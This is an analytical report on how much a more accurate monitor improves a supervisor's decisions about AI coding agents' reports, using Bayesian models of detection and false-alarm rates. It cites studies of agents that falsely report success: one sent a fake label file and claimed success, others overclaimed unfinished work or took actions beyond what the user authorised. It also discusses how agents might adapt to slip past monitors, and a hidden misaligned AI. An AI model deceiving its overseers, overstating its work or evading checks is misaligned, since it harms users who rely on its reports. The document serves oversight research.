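# The Value of Monitoring Precision When Supervising AI Systems Whose Signals Are Checked

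## The supervisor, the AI's signal and the monitor

The value of monitoring precision is how much a supervisor's decisions improve when she has a more accurate check on what an AI system reports to her. In a common case, a programmer gives a task to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. The agent returns a summary of its work. A test suite, another model or a colleague checks the summary or the work itself, and the programmer accepts or rejects the change. A more accurate check sometimes does not help her at all, because how much it helps also depends on her decision and on the agent's behaviour.

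This problem draws on several fields. Bayesian decision theory deals with how a person should revise her beliefs and act on them. The comparison of experiments, a branch of statistics that goes back to David Blackwell, ranks sources of information by the decisions they make possible. Economists have modelled senders who may lie to a listener who sometimes catches the lie, and inspectors who audit people with reasons to cheat. Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply parts of this work to AI.

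Supervising an AI system is a form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system. The paper divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It says oversight can work by a person taking over when the system fails, by a person and a system outperforming either alone, or by error detection, in which a person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Error detection is the relevant case here.

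### From the state to the payoff

The *state* is the fact the right decision depends on, such as whether a software change is safe. The *supervisor* is the person who decides, and she cannot observe the state directly or lacks the resources to. She starts with a *prior*, her probability for the state before she hears anything. The AI system then makes a *report* about the state, which economists would call a signal. The report is false if it does not match the state. A *monitor* checks the report and either raises a flag or does not. After seeing the report and whether it was flagged, the supervisor revises her probability, and the revised probability is called the *posterior*. She then acts, and her *payoff* depends on her action and the state.

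An AI's report does not always match the true state. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday errands in simulated applications and compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one errand, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label's attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion, so a supervisor who used that score as her monitor would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both agents.

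How often this happens in ordinary work is less clear. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They count a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or fail to support it. An unsupported claim can still be true by luck, and a long report with one bad sentence counts the same as a fabricated one, so this figure is not the share of false reports in the sense used here. It is still high enough to make a check worth considering. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. Users may be quicker to object to a fix that does not work than to other errors, which could inflate that share, but the tendency to overstate success fits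 the example below, in which the dangerous report is "safe".

### Four monitors and what each one checks

*Automated tests* run the code and compare its behaviour with expected results. They don't use the agent's summary, and they check only the parts of the work that someone wrote a test for. They can be wrong in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, describes overly strict tests that reject correct solutions because of details the task never specified, and low-coverage tests that accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

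A second model can read the agent's output or watch its actions. Yang and colleagues, for example, built a detector that compares each claim in a work report with the session log. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which reads a proposed change with access to the whole codebase and can execute code. Anthropic's coding tool has a classifier that judges each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent's explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

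A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now uses with its Gemini models. Those probes look for users who want help with cyberattacks, so they check the request rather than the model's answer. In an experiment closer to the subject of this report, Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through a separate open model and trained probes on that model's internal activity to recognise false, evasive or incomplete reports. They call that experiment preliminary.

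*Human spot checks* are the oldest kind of monitoring, and what they check depends on who does them and when. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written changes that had already passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR corrected for noise in their judgments. That noise was considerable, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged years before.

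A monitor's error rate is defined only once the state has been specified, as the METR result shows. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The headline result is therefore accurate if the state is "the project would accept this change", but it understates how well the tests did if the state is "this change works".

### Detection, false alarms and three meanings of "precision"

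Two numbers describe a monitor. The *detection rate*, *q*, is the probability that it flags a false report. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that it flags a true one. Machine-learning papers call *q* the recall or true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, and they often quote the miss rate, 1 − *q*.

Neither *q* nor *f* is very informative alone. A monitor that flags everything has *q* = 1, and a monitor that never flags has *f* = 0, but both are useless. A monitor with *q* = *f* is also useless, because it flags true and false reports equally often. *What Did the Agent Actually Do? (2026)*, a study of monitors for long-running agents, reports the two rates together because a drop in false alarms alone could mean that the monitor has become worse at catching anything.

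Most monitors let the operator trade false alarms against misses. A probe, for instance, produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Anthropic's classifier makes this trade in two steps. A quick first pass flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second pass over the flagged actions cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In the notation here, the full system has *q* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004, measured on actions instead of reports. The miss rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from 52 actions, while the false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions.

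Published figures often don't give *q* and *f* directly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI that denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test set, which is a detection rate. The system also approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted environment. The remaining 0.9% is the false-alarm rate only if all of those requests were harmless, and some of the denials may have been correct.

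Human supervisors can also have a low detection rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product that contains the classifier. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so the gap may well be smaller for people protecting their own servers.

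The word "precision" needs some care, because it has three meanings in the literatures that bear on this problem:

- In ordinary speech, and in much writing on oversight, it means the accuracy of a check in general.
- In machine learning it means the share of flags that are correct. Trębacz and colleagues use the word this way when they explain why their code reviewer gives up some recall for precision: programmers stop reading a reviewer that is usually wrong. *CURA (2026)*, a study of agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse, turns the same measure on the agent itself and calls the share of its success claims that are true "claim precision".
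- In statistics it is the inverse of a variance. If a monitor returned a number equal to the truth plus random noise with variance σ², its precision would be 1/σ². Economic models with continuous signals usually have this in mind.

*Monitoring precision* here means how well the monitor separates false reports from true ones, as measured by *q* and *f* together. This is closest to the everyday sense of "precision". The machine-learning measure, the share of flags that are correct, is unsuitable here because by Bayes' rule it also depends on how common false reports are, so it can change even when the monitor doesn't. One monitor is clearly more precise than another if it has a higher *q* and no higher *f*, or a lower *f* and no lower *q*.

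### A running example

An AI coding agent reports whether a software change is safe. One change in three is safe. The supervisor approves or rejects each change. She scores 1 for approving a safe change or rejecting an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the supervisor believes with probability *p* that a change is safe. Her *expected payoff*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is *p* if she approves and 1 − *p* if she rejects. Approving is at least as good when *p* ≥ 1/2, so her *decision threshold*, *t*, is 1/2. The threshold depends on the stakes, not on the monitor. If approving an unsafe change did nine times as much damage as rejecting a safe one, she would need *p* ≥ 9/10 to approve.

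With no information beyond the prior, *p* is 1/3, so the supervisor rejects everything and is right 2/3 of the time. The *value of supervision* is her expected payoff from acting on the report and the monitor together, minus this baseline of 2/3. It cannot exceed 1/3, because at best she is right every time. The *value of the monitor* is the part of the value of supervision that she would lose if she had only the report.

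The value of supervision differs from the value of the monitor. If the agent always tells the truth, for example, the supervisor follows its report and is always right, so supervision is worth the full 1/3 and the monitor is worth nothing, however good it is.

Now take an agent that reports "safe" every time. Its report carries no information, and without a monitor she is back to rejecting everything. Give her a monitor with *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 and let 300 changes go by:

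| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe change (report true) | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Unsafe change (report false) | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Of the 130 changes without a flag, 90 are safe, well over half, so she approves all 130 and rejects the flagged ones. She is right on 90 + 160 = 250 of the 300 changes, or 5/6. Supervision is worth 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6, all of it from the monitor.

The second agent is more realistic than it looks. In *CURA*, the stronger of two agents solved 290 of 361 tasks and never reported failure, while the weaker one reported failure 142 times. Claim precision was 80.7% for the stronger agent and 44.9% for the weaker one, so a supervisor has little idea how reliable a claim of success is until she knows which agent made it.

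Measuring a monitor by its effect on decisions can give a very different answer from measuring its accuracy. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider a monitor that predicts whether an agent's attempt at a task will fail, so that the operator can abandon it and restart. They calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 attempts would succeed and 50 would fail, and that the monitor is right about 90% of each group. It then stops 45 failing attempts and 5 good ones. Whether this helps depends on how often fresh attempts succeed. If they never do, the operator loses 5 successes. If they succeed 80% of the time, the 50 restarts produce 40 successes, for a net gain of 35.

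### Three questions about the AI

The calculation with 300 changes assumed that the agent would keep reporting "safe" no matter which monitor was used. Models built by economists and AI researchers differ in assumptions like this one.

An AI agent's behaviour is fixed if it makes false reports at the same rate under any monitor. This seems a fair description of honest mistakes. An agent that misreads a log file will do so whether or not anyone is checking, at least until someone retrains it.

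An agent might adapt its reports to the monitor because it has information about the check, or because training rewarded whatever got past a similar one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents (2026)* offers the second as a possible explanation for why agents oversell unfinished work, though it does not test this. As tasks get harder, finishing them takes more effort while claiming to have finished still takes little, and training that does not distinguish the two rewards both. There is little evidence on whether agents adapt to monitors in actual use. Trębacz and colleagues look for adaptation by comparing how often their reviewer's comments lead to a correction, which is 46% of the time on code from OpenAI's own agent and 53% on code from people. They take this as a sign that the reviewer still works about equally well on both. But the comparison covers only problems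 that the reviewer raised, so it would miss an agent that had learned to get problems past the reviewer.

An agent that does adapt may be able to bind itself in advance to a known way of reporting in each state, which economists call *commitment*. If it can't, the supervisor has to work out what the agent would gain by saying "safe" in the current case.

*Is the AI penalized when it is caught?* When Anthropic's system blocks an action, the agent only has to try again. The system stops the agent and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. That is a mild penalty. With a harsher one, such as removing permissions or ending the deployment, the monitor could change what the agent does as well as what the supervisor believes. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) studies relationships of this kind, in which current evidence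 determines the agent's later permissions. The paper distinguishes a monitor's capacity, meaning how informative its evidence is, from how the designer uses that evidence. Greater capacity gives the designer more options, but withholding some of what the monitor finds can still be better, because how the designer uses the evidence also affects the agent's incentives.

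## How a check changes what the supervisor should believe

In the example with 300 changes, the monitor let 130 reports through without a flag, and 90 of those were true. The supervisor's belief that such a change is safe should rise from 1/3 to 90/130, or about 0.69. After a flag, it should fall to 10/170, or about 0.06. Bayes' rule gives the corresponding numbers for any prior, agent and monitor if the agent's behaviour is fixed. The rule is the natural benchmark, although people often revise their beliefs by more or less than it requires.

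### The posterior after a "safe" report

Let *μ* be the prior probability that a change is safe. Suppose the agent has a fixed way of reporting, in which it reports "safe" with probability *s* when the change is safe and with probability *u* when the change is unsafe. A perfectly truthful agent has *s* = 1 and *u* = 0.

An unflagged "safe" can come about in two ways. Either the change is safe, the agent reports this and the monitor raises no false alarm, or the change is unsafe, the agent reports "safe" anyway and the monitor misses it. The posterior is the share of the total probability that belongs to the safe case:

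P(safe | "safe", no flag) = μs(1 − f) / (μs(1 − f) + (1 − μ)u(1 − q))

After a flag, the monitor's terms change and everything else stays the same:

P(safe | "safe", flag) = μsf / (μsf + (1 − μ)uq)

When *f* = 0, these are the formulas that Min and Ederer (2025) derive in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* for a receiver who sometimes catches a sender's lies.

The same rule is easier to read in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a belief of 1/3 is odds of 1/2. For a report of "safe":

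odds after no flag = μ/(1 − μ) × s/u × (1 − f)/(1 − q)

odds after a flag = μ/(1 − μ) × s/u × f/q

The first term is the prior odds, and each later factor is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the change is safe than if it is unsafe. The factor *s*/*u* comes from the agent's report, and the last factor comes from the monitor. An agent that always reports "safe" has *s*/*u* = 1, so its report leaves the odds unchanged and only the monitor's result can change them. With *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a clean result multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a flag divides them by 8.

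The miss rate mostly determines how much a clean result should change the supervisor's belief, and the false-alarm rate mostly determines how much a flag should. If this monitor's miss rate is halved to 0.1, a clean result multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 4.5, while a flag divides them by 9 instead of 8. If the false-alarm rate is halved instead, a flag divides the odds by 16 instead of 8, but a clean result multiplies them by only 4.75 instead of 4.5.

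Language models that check for fabricated citations show the same pattern. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested which entries models flagged in a mix of real and fabricated bibliography entries. GPT-5.1 on its own flagged 83.7% of the fabricated entries and 41.1% of the real ones. When it could look entries up in databases, those rates rose to 96.7% and 47.8%. In both cases the model was about twice as likely to flag a fabricated entry as a real one, so the lookups made flags no more informative. But they did make clean results more informative. A real entry was 3.6 times as likely as a fabricated one to get a clean result without lookups, and 16 times as likely with them.

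The posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must also average back to the prior. In the running example, 130/300 × 0.69 plus 170/300 × 0.06 is 1/3 again. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls a distribution of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible" and shows that every such distribution can come from some signal.

A more precise monitor can't make the supervisor more confident, on average, that her changes are safe. It spreads her beliefs further from the prior in both directions. A clean result can reassure her only if a flag would have worried her, so a test suite that would pass whatever the code did gives her no evidence.

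### Two agents with fixed behaviour

Agent A, from the example, reports "safe" every time. Agent B reports every safe change as "safe", but also reports half of the unsafe ones as "safe". Over 300 changes, A makes 300 "safe" reports, of which 200 are false. B makes 200 "safe" reports, of which 100 are false, and correctly reports "unsafe" for the other 100 changes.

If a monitor raises no false alarms (*f* = 0), a flag proves the report false. With such a monitor, after an unflagged "safe" report, the supervisor should believe the change is safe with probability 1/(3 − 2*q*) for A and 1/(2 − *q*) for B.

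| Detection rate *q* | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B's reports deserve more belief than A's at every detection rate below 1, with twice the odds of being true, because B sometimes admits that a change is unsafe. The supervisor's belief in either one's reports also rises faster as *q* grows, since each halving of the miss rate doubles the odds. For A, raising *q* from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.07 to her belief, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds 0.33. Her belief in A's reports reaches her decision threshold of 1/2 only at *q* = 0.5, which will affect how much the monitor is worth to her.

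Checking A's reports yields information even though A would have written the same thing in every case, because the check compares the report with the facts. Min and Ederer point out that lie detection makes a completely uninformative message impossible, and that how much the receiver learns depends on which constant message the sender picks. Suppose an agent reported "unsafe" every time to a monitor with *q* = 0.75 and *f* = 0. The monitor would flag a quarter of the reports, each flag would prove that the change was safe, and an unflagged "unsafe" would leave the supervisor's probability that the change is safe at 1/9. With agent A, the same monitor flags half of the reports, each flag proves that the change is unsafe, and an unflagged "safe" leaves that probability at 2/3.

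What "no flag" means also depends on how the monitor works. Min and Ederer note that ordinary fact-checking has three outcomes (true, false and unchecked), whereas their model has two. Suppose a colleague checks three quarters of A's reports and never makes a mistake. If the supervisor sees only his flags, he is equivalent to a monitor with *q* = 0.75, and her belief should be 2/3 for every unflagged change. If she also sees which reports he checked, she can be certain about the ones he cleared and should stay at 1/3 for the ones he didn't check. A record of what the monitor covered can therefore be useful even if the checking doesn't improve.

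### When false reports are rare

A and B both make false reports often. Suppose instead that only 1% of an agent's "safe" reports are false, and that the monitor has *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 are false, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 true reports, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. With agent A, 97% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

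A flag raises the probability that a report is false from 1% to 15%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. But a flagged change is still 85% likely to be safe, so a supervisor who can only approve or reject should approve it if her threshold is 1/2. She should reject it if her threshold is 9/10, as in the higher-stakes example.

When few people are guilty, most of those who fail a check can be innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, and assumes the polygraph is more accurate than the evidence supported. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the spies, 1,606 people fail and 1,598 of them are loyal. If they set it to protect loyal employees, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The Council concluded that a failed polygraph should at most start a detailed investigation,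 and noted that no more accurate follow-up test existed. The supervisor of a coding agent often has a better follow-up test, because she can run the code.

Published tests of AI monitors show the same problem. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabricated citations with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, the lowest of the language models working without lookups. If 2% of citations were fabricated, only 16% of its flags would be right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that falsely report success. When the detector flags a tenth of the agents' transcripts, half of the flags are false alarms, so the paper recommends using it to decide what a person should look at, not to act alone.

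For the same reason, a supervisor shouldn't assume that the share of correct flags in one setting will hold in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's results on three datasets. In two, most items were of the kind it was meant to detect, and its flags were right 95.5% of the time on average. In the third, only 10.5% of items were, and its flags were right 18.3% of the time. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the third dataset, but this used the dataset's true base rate and measured detection rate, which an operator would first have to find out.

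These calculations assume that *q* and *f* stay the same while the share of false reports changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, requiring that the distribution of the detector's scores within each class stay the same. The assumption may not hold. Kim and colleagues found that most language models flag too many papers published after their training data ends, so the false-alarm rate depends on how recent the references are. And when an agent improves, the few false reports it still makes may be subtle ones that are harder to catch.

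### Checks that share their mistakes

Adding a second monitor can increase detection, but the gain depends on whether it misses the same false reports as the first. Suppose each monitor catches three quarters of false reports (*q* = 0.75) and neither raises false alarms. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 false report in 16. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, they still miss 1 in 4. For agent A, two clean results justify a belief of 0.89 that the report is true if the misses are independent, but only 0.67 if the second monitor is a copy, the same as after one clean result.

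The supervisor can multiply the two monitors' likelihood ratios only if their false reports are independent, meaning that one monitor's miss doesn't make the other's more likely. Two good monitors agree most of the time because both are usually right, and that agreement doesn't violate this condition. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) has to assume that clues are independent because its simulated listeners judge each other's honesty by this kind of multiplication.

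In general, if both monitors have miss rate *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), so the size of *ρ* matters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the monitors' misses had the same correlation and *m* = 1/4, both monitors would miss about 1 false report in 7, and the supervisor's belief in a report from agent A that neither monitor flagged should be 0.79.

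Kohli uses the correlation *ρ* to calculate how many independent judges a panel of *k* judges is equivalent to, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), which gives 2.2 for the panel of nine. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% that independence predicts.

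The test itself may explain some of this. A third of the items came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, so the "correct" answer was sometimes debatable. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explains only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. It is harder to say how well the 0.39 figure applies to monitoring coding agents, which is a very different task.

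Other comparisons also find large correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A strong monitor from the same developer as the agent may therefore miss the mistakes that the agent is prone to make, and a detection rate measured on another model's mistakes would then be too optimistic. Using a different type of automated judge may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between two types.

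Monitors can also share a mistake because they look at the same evidence. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it had grasped it. A second viewer of the same video would probably have made the same mistake, while a second camera would have helped. For software, I expect that running the code would add more to a reading of the agent's summary than a second reading would, though that depends on what the tests cover.

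*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even a full list of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. For example, three monitors might each miss a quarter of false reports, with each pair both missing 1 in 16, as independent monitors would. If all three were fully independent, the panel would miss 1 in 64. But the three might never miss the same report, or the third might miss every report that the other two both miss, in which case the panel misses 1 in 16 and the third monitor adds nothing to the other two. To tell these cases apart, the supervisor has to count the false reports that got past every monitor, which requires another way of learning the truth.

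### When the detection rate is uncertain

The supervisor rarely knows *q* exactly. For example, the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's classifier has a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

This uncertainty about *q* doesn't change what the supervisor should believe after a single report. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The probability that the monitor misses a given false report is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, just as if *q* were known to be 0.75. In both cases, the supervisor should believe with probability 2/3 that an unflagged "safe" from agent A is true.

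Uncertainty about *q* does make a difference when checks are repeated. Suppose the monitor examines the same unsafe change twice, with an independent chance *q* of catching the problem each time. If *q* is known to be 0.75, the monitor misses twice with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, that probability is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125, twice as high. After two clean results on a change by agent A, the supervisor should therefore assign a probability of 0.8, not 0.89, to the change being safe.

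The reason is that a perfect monitor never misses, so after one miss *q* must be 0.5, and the chance of a second miss is 1/2 instead of 1/4. Uncertainty about *q* thus has the same effect as correlated errors (here the correlation is 1/3), even though the checks are independent once *q* is known. The gap widens with the length of the run. Ten misses in a row are 512 times as probable as the supervisor would calculate by raising the average miss rate to the tenth power. A long series of clean results is still good evidence, but that calculation would make her badly overconfident.

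The supervisor may be unwilling to assign probabilities to the possible values of *q*. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) represents fact-checking by a set of possible detection probabilities rather than a single number for each case. If she took this approach and knew only that *q* lies between 0.5 and 1, she could conclude only that her belief after an unflagged report from agent A should lie between 0.5 and 1.

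### When the AI's honesty is uncertain

So far the supervisor has known whether she is dealing with A or B. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the agent is honest, so its reports always match the state, and a 0.2 probability that it behaves like A. The agent reports "safe", and a monitor with *f* = 0 raises no flag. How much should she now trust the agent?

After an unflagged "safe" report, the supervisor's belief that the agent is honest should fall from 0.8 to 0.57 if *q* = 0. An honest agent reports "safe" only when the change is safe, which is a third of the time, while A always does, so A is three times as likely to send the report. With *q* = 0.75, the monitor would have caught many of A's false reports, so A is only 1.5 times as likely as an honest agent to produce an unflagged "safe", and the belief in honesty should be 0.73. With *q* = 1, A and an honest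 agent are equally likely to produce one, so the belief stays at 0.8. No monitor of this kind can raise it above 0.8 after an unflagged "safe".

An "unsafe" report raises the supervisor's trust, because A never makes one, and a flag proves that the agent is A. With *q* = 0.75, an "unsafe" report has probability 0.53, an unflagged "safe" report has probability 0.37 and a flag has probability 0.10. Her belief that the agent is honest becomes 1, 0.73 or 0 respectively. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her initial belief of 0.8. If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a flag no longer proves that the agent is A, but it still lowers her belief in honesty to 0.2.

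Her belief about the change moves the other way. After an unflagged "safe", she should think the change safe with probability 0.71 if *q* = 0 and 0.91 if *q* = 0.75, both above the prior of 1/3. An honest agent never calls an unsafe change safe and A always does, so she can average the two rates and use *u* = 0.2 in the posterior formula. Min and Ederer average truth-telling rates in the same way when their receiver doesn't know whether the sender is bound by its commitment. Averaging would give the wrong answer if the dishonest agent were also harder to catch, because *u* and *q* would then vary together.

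The effect on trust becomes large over many reports. Suppose the agent reports "safe" on ten unrelated changes in a row and a monitor with *q* = 0.75 flags none of them. The supervisor's belief that the agent is honest should drop to about 6%. An honest agent produces this record only if all ten changes are safe, which happens once in 59,049 runs, while A gets ten "safe" reports past the monitor once in 1,024. The result depends heavily on how common safe changes are. If nine in ten were safe, the same record would leave the belief in honesty at about 75%.

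Assuming only two types of agent is a simplification. In Tian's framework, an agent's private characteristics include its capability, beliefs and access to information as well as its objective. An agent that reports "safe" too often might be incompetent rather than dishonest, and a flag alone doesn't show which. The calculation also assumes A is clumsy enough never to report "unsafe". The misaligned AI in *Friend or Foe* (2025) is more careful. It knows the truth and wants to hurt the person relying on it, but it makes only those false reports that won't give it away.

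## What extra precision is worth when the AI's behaviour is fixed

A more precise monitor spreads the supervisor's beliefs further from her prior, but she gains only if one of the new beliefs leads her to act differently. If she was going to reject a change anyway, learning that it is even less likely to be safe is worth nothing. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) define the *confidence set* as all the beliefs at which every action that was best before the information arrived is still best. They show that information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving the supervisor's belief outside this set.

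With a threshold of 1/2 and a belief of 1/3, the supervisor's confidence set runs from 0 to 1/2. If her belief is exactly 1/2, approving and rejecting are equally good, so the set contains only 1/2 and any news moves her belief outside it.

### What a monitor is worth with each agent

Suppose the monitor raises no false alarms (*f* = 0). Without a monitor, the supervisor rejects all of agent A's changes, so a flag only confirms her decision. A clean result brings her up to her threshold only when *q* reaches 0.5, so a monitor with a lower detection rate never changes a decision and is worth zero. If *q* is above 0.5, she approves the unflagged changes. Out of 300 changes, she approves the 100 safe ones and 200(1 − *q*) unsafe ones, so the monitor is worth (100 − 200(1 − *q*))/300, or (2*q* − 1)/3, per change.

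Agent B admits that half of the unsafe changes are unsafe and reports the rest as safe. When it reports "safe", the supervisor believes the change is safe with probability exactly 1/2. Without a monitor, she is right about 2/3 of all changes whether she approves or rejects the ones reported safe. Rejecting them means rejecting every change, which she could do without B's reports, so the reports alone are worth nothing to her even though they carry information. With a monitor, she approves the "safe" reports that aren't flagged and rejects those that are. In 300 changes the monitor catches 100*q* false reports, each of which she would otherwise have been wrong to approve, so the monitor is worth *q*/3.

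| Detection rate *q* | Monitor's value with A | Monitor's value with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The curves differ at the start because B's "safe" brings the supervisor to her threshold and A's leaves her well below it. Later improvements are worth more with A. Going from *q* = 0.5 to *q* = 1 adds 0.33 with A and 0.17 with B, because A makes twice as many false reports for the monitor to catch. (A monitor's value can also be flat at first because the AI adapts its reports, which is a different mechanism.)

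A's flat region also depends on the stakes. If rejecting a safe change were three times as bad as approving an unsafe one, the supervisor's threshold would be 1/4. She would approve A's changes by default, and every flag would change her decision. A supervisor who handles several kinds of change may face no flat region. If her prior is 0.6 for some of A's changes, she approves those by default, and the monitor is worth 0.4*q* on each of them, however small *q* is.

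A monitor is worth more if the supervisor can see which reports he checked. The colleague who checks three quarters of A's reports without mistakes is worth 1/6 if the supervisor sees only his flags. If she also sees which reports he cleared, he is worth 1/4, because she can approve those and reject the rest. In general, a colleague who checks a share *c* of the reports without mistakes and records which ones is worth *c*/3. Even checking one report in ten has some value, because each clearance is conclusive.

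### Why the first small amount can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under seemingly mild conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If a larger amount is worth something, information must therefore have increasing returns over some range. Economists call this a *nonconcavity*, because a curve that starts flat and later rises can't be concave.

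Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the conditions. There are finitely many states and finitely many signals, and a number *θ* measures the amount of information, with *θ* = 0 meaning none. The theorem then needs two things:

- The probability of each signal in each state is differentiable in *θ* at zero, so information doesn't arrive too suddenly.
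- As *θ* shrinks to zero, the best action after every signal approaches one and the same action, *a*₀.

The argument considers what a small increase in *θ* changes. It makes some signals more common and others rarer, but near zero the decision maker does almost the same thing after all of them, so this hardly affects her payoff. It also shifts her actions a little, but a small move away from the best action gains or loses almost nothing. Written out, the marginal value at zero is

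V′(0) = Σₛ μ(s) u(a₀, s) Σᵧ P′(y | s)

where *u* is the payoff and P′(*y* | *s*) is the rate at which the probability of signal *y* in state *s* changes with *θ*. The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of the signals always add up to 1.

Agent A satisfies these conditions with *θ* = *q*, and its curve is flatter than the theorem requires, since the value stays at zero up to *q* = 0.5. Agent B violates the condition on actions, because for any *q* above zero the supervisor rejects what the monitor flags and approves what it doesn't, and those two actions don't converge as *q* shrinks. Chade and Schlee give an example of the same kind, in which a person who is indifferent at her prior gains *θ*/2 however small *θ* is.

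The result can also fail when a signal is conclusive. In another of Chade and Schlee's examples, one signal occurs only in one of two states, and there only with probability *θ*. However small *θ* is, seeing that signal reveals the state. When *f* = 0, a flag is such a signal. For the agent that the supervisor thought 80% likely to be honest and that is otherwise like A, a "safe" report leaves her belief at 0.71, so she isn't indifferent. A monitor still has value from the start, because a flag lowers that belief to 0.

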